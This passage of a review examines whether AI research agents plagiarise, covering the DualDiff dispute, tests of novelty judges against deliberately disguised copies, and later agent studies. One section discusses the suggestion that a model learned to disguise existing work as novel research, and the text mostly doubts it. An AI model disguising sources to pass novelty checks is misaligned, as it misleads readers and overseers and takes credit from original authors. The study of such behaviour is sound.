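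RINI improves the judging step and adds a step for giving credit. It does not improve search, because the researchers supplied the right paper. Nobody told the models to hide a source, but the researchers gave them the research problem and a possible method, so the experiment did not test whether a research agent would copy a method on its own.

### Copies nobody asked for

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing undirected copying. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas from the abstracts of recent papers, and a second model looked for any that an earlier paper had carried out. They then tested two judges on 407 of these apparent duplicates. ClaimNov rejected 17.7%, while the simpler judge that read the eight closest abstracts rejected 55.0%. The comparison is biased towards the simpler judge because the model that labelled the duplicates had read the same abstracts.

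Human annotators checked 15 of the apparent duplicates and agreed that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov caught one of the nine. The simpler judge caught seven, but also rejected three of the six that the annotators considered new. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate. Still, ClaimNov had caught 97% of the deliberate disguises, so a high score on those may be a poor guide to how well a check catches copying that no one requested.

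## Claims of novelty since the study

Finding an earlier paper with the same method doesn't prove that the later document plagiarised it. Gupta and Pruthi gave their highest similarity score to a paper written by The AI Scientist, a research agent that also runs experiments. The earlier paper's lead author reportedly thought the two were closely similar but didn't consider it plagiarism.

### The DualDiff paper

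"DualDiff" was one of the ten papers that Lu and colleagues used to demonstrate the agent. It concerns diffusion models, which generate data by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. DualDiff uses two networks, called experts, to do the removing, and a gate that decides how much each one counts:

combined output = *w*₁ × (output of expert 1) + *w*₂ × (output of expert 2)

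The system learns the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ during training. An extra term in the training objective, the "diversity loss", discourages the two experts from producing the same output.

Gupta and Pruthi traced this design to *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, a preprint that Park, Go and colleagues posted in March 2024.

| Part | DualDiff | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Two, with their outputs combined | Several inside one large network, only some of them active at each step |
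| Gate | Learned weights | The same mechanism, according to Gupta and Pruthi |
| Extra training term | "Diversity loss", based on distances between pairs | "Diffusion prior loss", also based on distances between pairs |
| Data | Low-dimensional | Images |

Gupta and Pruthi also described DualDiff as handling data at a lower and a higher resolution, an idea they traced to a 2023 paper by Gu and colleagues. They acknowledged that both earlier papers had explored these concepts "in different contexts".

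The match looks weaker than the one between the "semantic resonance" proposal and its source. Machine learning researchers have used gates to weight the outputs of several experts since the early 1990s, so two papers can both use a gate without one borrowing from the other. The extra training terms also serve different purposes. Park and colleagues' term encourages similar denoising steps to share experts, whereas the diversity loss pushes the experts to differ from one another.

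Gupta and Pruthi reported that Byeongjun Park, lead author of the earlier paper, and Park's co-authors read both works and confirmed the assessment. Joeran Beel, a computer scientist who co-wrote a critical evaluation of The AI Scientist, gave a different account of Park's view. According to Beel's summary of a feature in *Nature*, Park said the works were closely similar but that the similarity fell short of plagiarism.

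Both accounts could be accurate. Someone can accept a similarity score of 5 and still reject the word "plagiarism", or a different co-author may have answered the email. Removing this case would only lower the study's count from 12 documents to 11 (22%). But other source authors may also have agreed that the methods matched without agreeing that this was plagiarism.

Beel also reported that the makers of The AI Scientist defended many of the uncited overlaps as omissions that human authors commonly make. Some evidence supports this defense. Liu and colleagues collected 160 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023 in which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already established one of the claimed contributions. The conference accepted 62 of them. Liu and colleagues went looking for such overlaps, so the collection can't show how common they are, and some of the papers may have cited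 the earlier work. It does show that human papers are often accepted even when a reviewer disputes a contribution.

People make the same omission, but Park and colleagues should still have been cited. The AI Scientist searches for papers to cite in up to 20 rounds, yet it did not cite theirs.

### Whether the model learned to disguise its sources

Gupta and Pruthi suggested that the renaming in the "semantic resonance" proposal could be adversarial behaviour, in which the model "has learned to disguise existing work as novel research". This would require that the source influenced the proposal and that training rewarded the model for hiding it, but a match between the two methods does not establish either.

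It is doubtful that the preprint by Park and colleagues even influenced DualDiff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models Lu and colleagues used, has training data up to April 2024, a month after Park and colleagues posted the preprint. The preprint may have appeared in that data once or twice, or not at all.

A more ordinary explanation for the new names is that research agents are typically prompted for novel and unconventional ideas, and machine learning researchers routinely coin names for their methods. A model that imitates their papers will name whatever method it describes, including an old one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal to plagiarise on request is only weak evidence against a learned habit of disguise, since a model can refuse such a request and still reuse a method when nobody mentions copying.

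Training the same model with and without the source paper would test whether the paper influenced the proposal. If the method appeared equally often in proposals from both versions, it probably did not come from the paper. Testing for disguise would also require comparing models that were rewarded in training for passing novelty checks with models that were not.

### Credit without intent

Under the US federal misconduct rule, a finding of plagiarism requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so a student who carries out an AI-generated proposal in good faith would usually not be found to have plagiarized. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier author may still have been wronged.

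They imagine a researcher who uses a paragraph from ChatGPT that closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by "Smith", which the researcher has never read. The researcher gains credit for Smith's idea, and Smith loses it. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT, even with every prompt attached, keeps the researcher from taking undue credit but still leaves Smith without any. If "García" found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and "Müller" repaired it in 1981, readers of the new paper also won't know to look for García's or Müller's work.

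Responsibility depends on how the idea reached the output. A user who pasted Smith's paper into the prompt should have read it. If a search tool retrieved the paper, the tool could in principle have passed on the reference. The case is hardest when the model learned the idea during training, because the user and the developer may both be unable to see the connection to the paper.

The Stanford pipeline could have saved the retrieved abstracts alongside the ideas it generated with them, giving a later reader ten papers to check first.

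Earp and colleagues compare the training case to advice from a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago and has forgotten the source. The colleague can bear part of the blame, but a language model is not a moral agent, so in the AI case nobody bears that part. Earp and colleagues suggest that users could search the literature for unacknowledged sources before publishing. Automated searches have often missed disguised sources, so this would catch only some of them.

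Earp and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the argument. Smith has a clear complaint only if her paper influenced the output, and a model might have produced the same idea even if she had never written it. When a paper is obscure, usually no one can tell whether it influenced the output.

By custom, researchers who learn that someone else had their idea first are expected to cite that person, even if they came up with it independently. On this view, how much blame an author deserves depends on their intent and on whether the earlier work influenced them, but whoever publishes the new work has to search for earlier versions of the idea and correct the record if they find one.

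### Ratings of newer systems

Several groups have since measured the novelty of AI-generated research by collecting ratings or comparing ideas with a fixed set of papers. None of the studies described below told experts to assume the ideas were copied and search the literature for a source.

Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, came closest to the original question. They suspected that agents working in several stages would plagiarise less than a model answering a single prompt. Six experts each rated five anonymous proposals, one from each of five workflows, on a scale from 0 to 5.

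| Workflow | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Google Co-Scientist (several agents debate an idea) | 4.17 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (reads many abstracts and looks for gaps) | 4.17 | 2.83 |
| GPT Deep Research (splits a problem into subquestions) | 3.83 | 3.00 |
| Sakana AI v2 (mutates and selects ideas) | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| Reflection (drafts, criticises and revises) | 2.17 | 2.50 |

Each average rests on six ratings. The published scores by field are consistent only if one expert judged each field, except industry, which had two. The joint leaders each scored two points more than Deep Research when the six ratings are summed. Reflection's last place is harder to attribute to chance. It is also a little surprising, because that workflow included a critic meant to spot overlap with existing literature.

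Saraogi and colleagues said that they had neither repeated the plagiarism search nor used software to compare the proposals with the literature, but they took the high scores as evidence that multi-stage workflows can reduce plagiarism. The scores don't show this, because the Stanford reviewers also gave AI proposals high novelty scores, and two of the four published examples turned out to match earlier work.

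A much larger survey asked scientists to rate ideas in their own research areas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, contacted scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The researchers extracted the question and background from each paper, removed the original hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose new ones. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

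The closer an AI idea came to a scientist's own hypothesis, the less novel the scientist rated it and the more willing they were to adopt it. So the raters noticed when an idea resembled their own work. The survey did not test whether they would notice a resemblance to a stranger's paper, as catching a disguised copy usually requires.

Bao and colleagues also compared the scientists' ratings with those of three AI judges from 2025. The correlation did not exceed 0.35 on any measure, partly because the judges gave nearly everything a score slightly above the middle. This is a reason to be cautious about any study in which language models rate novelty.

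### A narrower range of ideas

An agent that keeps returning to the same few ideas may be more likely to land on one that somebody has already published. In the 2025 study, Gupta and Pruthi measured this using titles. For each of their twelve topics, they took about 100 titles of human papers and up to 100 titles of AI proposals, and converted each title into a vector *x*. They then computed the average squared distance from the centre *c* of each group:

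spread = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*xᵢ* − *c*‖²

On average, the AI titles had 0.76 times the spread of the human ones. Because the formula squares the distances, a typical AI title was about 13% closer to the centre (√0.76 ≈ 0.87). A simple classifier based only on which words appeared in a title told the two groups apart 94.2% of the time.

Gupta and Pruthi acknowledged that titles are a crude measure. The comparison also favours the humans, because their titles came from many research groups, while one model wrote all the AI titles using the same pipeline. A hundred titles from one laboratory might cluster too.

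Newer models may do better. Bao and colleagues found that models without a reasoning stage produced very similar hypotheses for the same paper, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range. The researchers could not firmly conclude whether that range matched that of human scientists. Scientists seldom propose that an effect does not exist, and every model proposed this even less often.

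In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang studied whole agents, generating 37,802 ideas with four agent frameworks and six models. They concluded that the agents narrow the search.

### What agents produce when they finish the work

In November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published *A Society of AI Scientists*, which reports the largest trial of autonomous research so far. Maier (2026) describes the trial in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two thirds of them on Claude models. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics, and the agents wrote 936 studies with code and data. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models.

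Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with 202 human preprints from the same months, without seeing who wrote them. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The novelty gap is small, and the judges were language models of the general kind that Bao and colleagues found unreliable.

Ahmad and colleagues found a much wider gap within one subject, continual learning, which is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. They compared 125 agent studies on the subject with 166 papers that major conferences had accepted.

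| | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing one | 76% | 11% |

Selection must explain part of the difference, because conference reviewers reject papers that offer nothing new and the agents' studies had passed no comparable filter. Most of those studies diagnosed a problem in a test setup that the agents had built, without proposing a solution. These studies are unoriginal in a different way from the 2024 proposals, because agents that propose no method can't present someone else's method as their own.

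Language models also seem to be weak at choosing research questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picked its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, but considered them good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop.

The most favourable evidence comes from the 3,000 ideas that Liu and colleagues generated with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In about 14% of them, a second model found at least one contribution that researchers published after March 2026 and no contribution that the closest earlier papers already contained. Sonnet 4.6 could not have taken those contributions from the later papers, because its training data ends in January 2026. But the starting abstracts came from 30 widely cited papers, and some of the ideas may have been next steps that many people in the field could see.

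### Open problems in mathematics

Novelty is easier to establish when a field keeps track of its unsolved problems. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The Quantum Insider explained in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about data with exponentially fewer reads of that data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day.

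Software has checked the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through it and understood it. Specialists had been looking for a proof for years, so they are very unlikely to have overlooked an earlier one. A new prompting method has no comparable history of failed attempts, and a reader has to search for a precedent without knowing whether one exists.

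A new theorem can still rest on borrowed ideas. A proof checker verifies that each step follows from the ones before, but it doesn't check whether an argument first appeared in an uncredited paper. People have to understand the proof to judge that. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a project in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable argument from a machine-checked proof that nobody yet understands. Until they succeed, they can't say whose earlier ideas it uses.

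Answers in biology take longer to confirm than those in mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate answer at almost no expense. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biological experiments are slow and expensive, and that each gives only part of the answer.

### The reverse transcriptase dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system is built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and sits beside repeated stretches of DNA that resemble CRISPR, the bacterial system adapted for gene editing. Its function was still unknown. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 agents had searched more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours.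 In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), Anthropic credited Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Within days, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen challenged the claim. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reported that the researcher's team had studied the same enzymes for four years, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) added that the researcher's unpublished doctoral work had described the pattern first. The researcher's most serious complaint, reported in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), was that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it.

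If the researcher is right about the dates, the Copenhagen team knew of the system first, but that would not show that the agents copied it. The enzymes exist in nature and their genes were in the sequences that the agents searched, so two groups could find them independently. The reports contain no evidence that the agents used the team's unpublished work.

Sharing research with Claude would matter only if the material later reached the agents, for instance through training data. The dates of the conversations, the rules on using them for training and the agents' logs could help establish whether it did. A literature search would not help because the Copenhagen work was unpublished.
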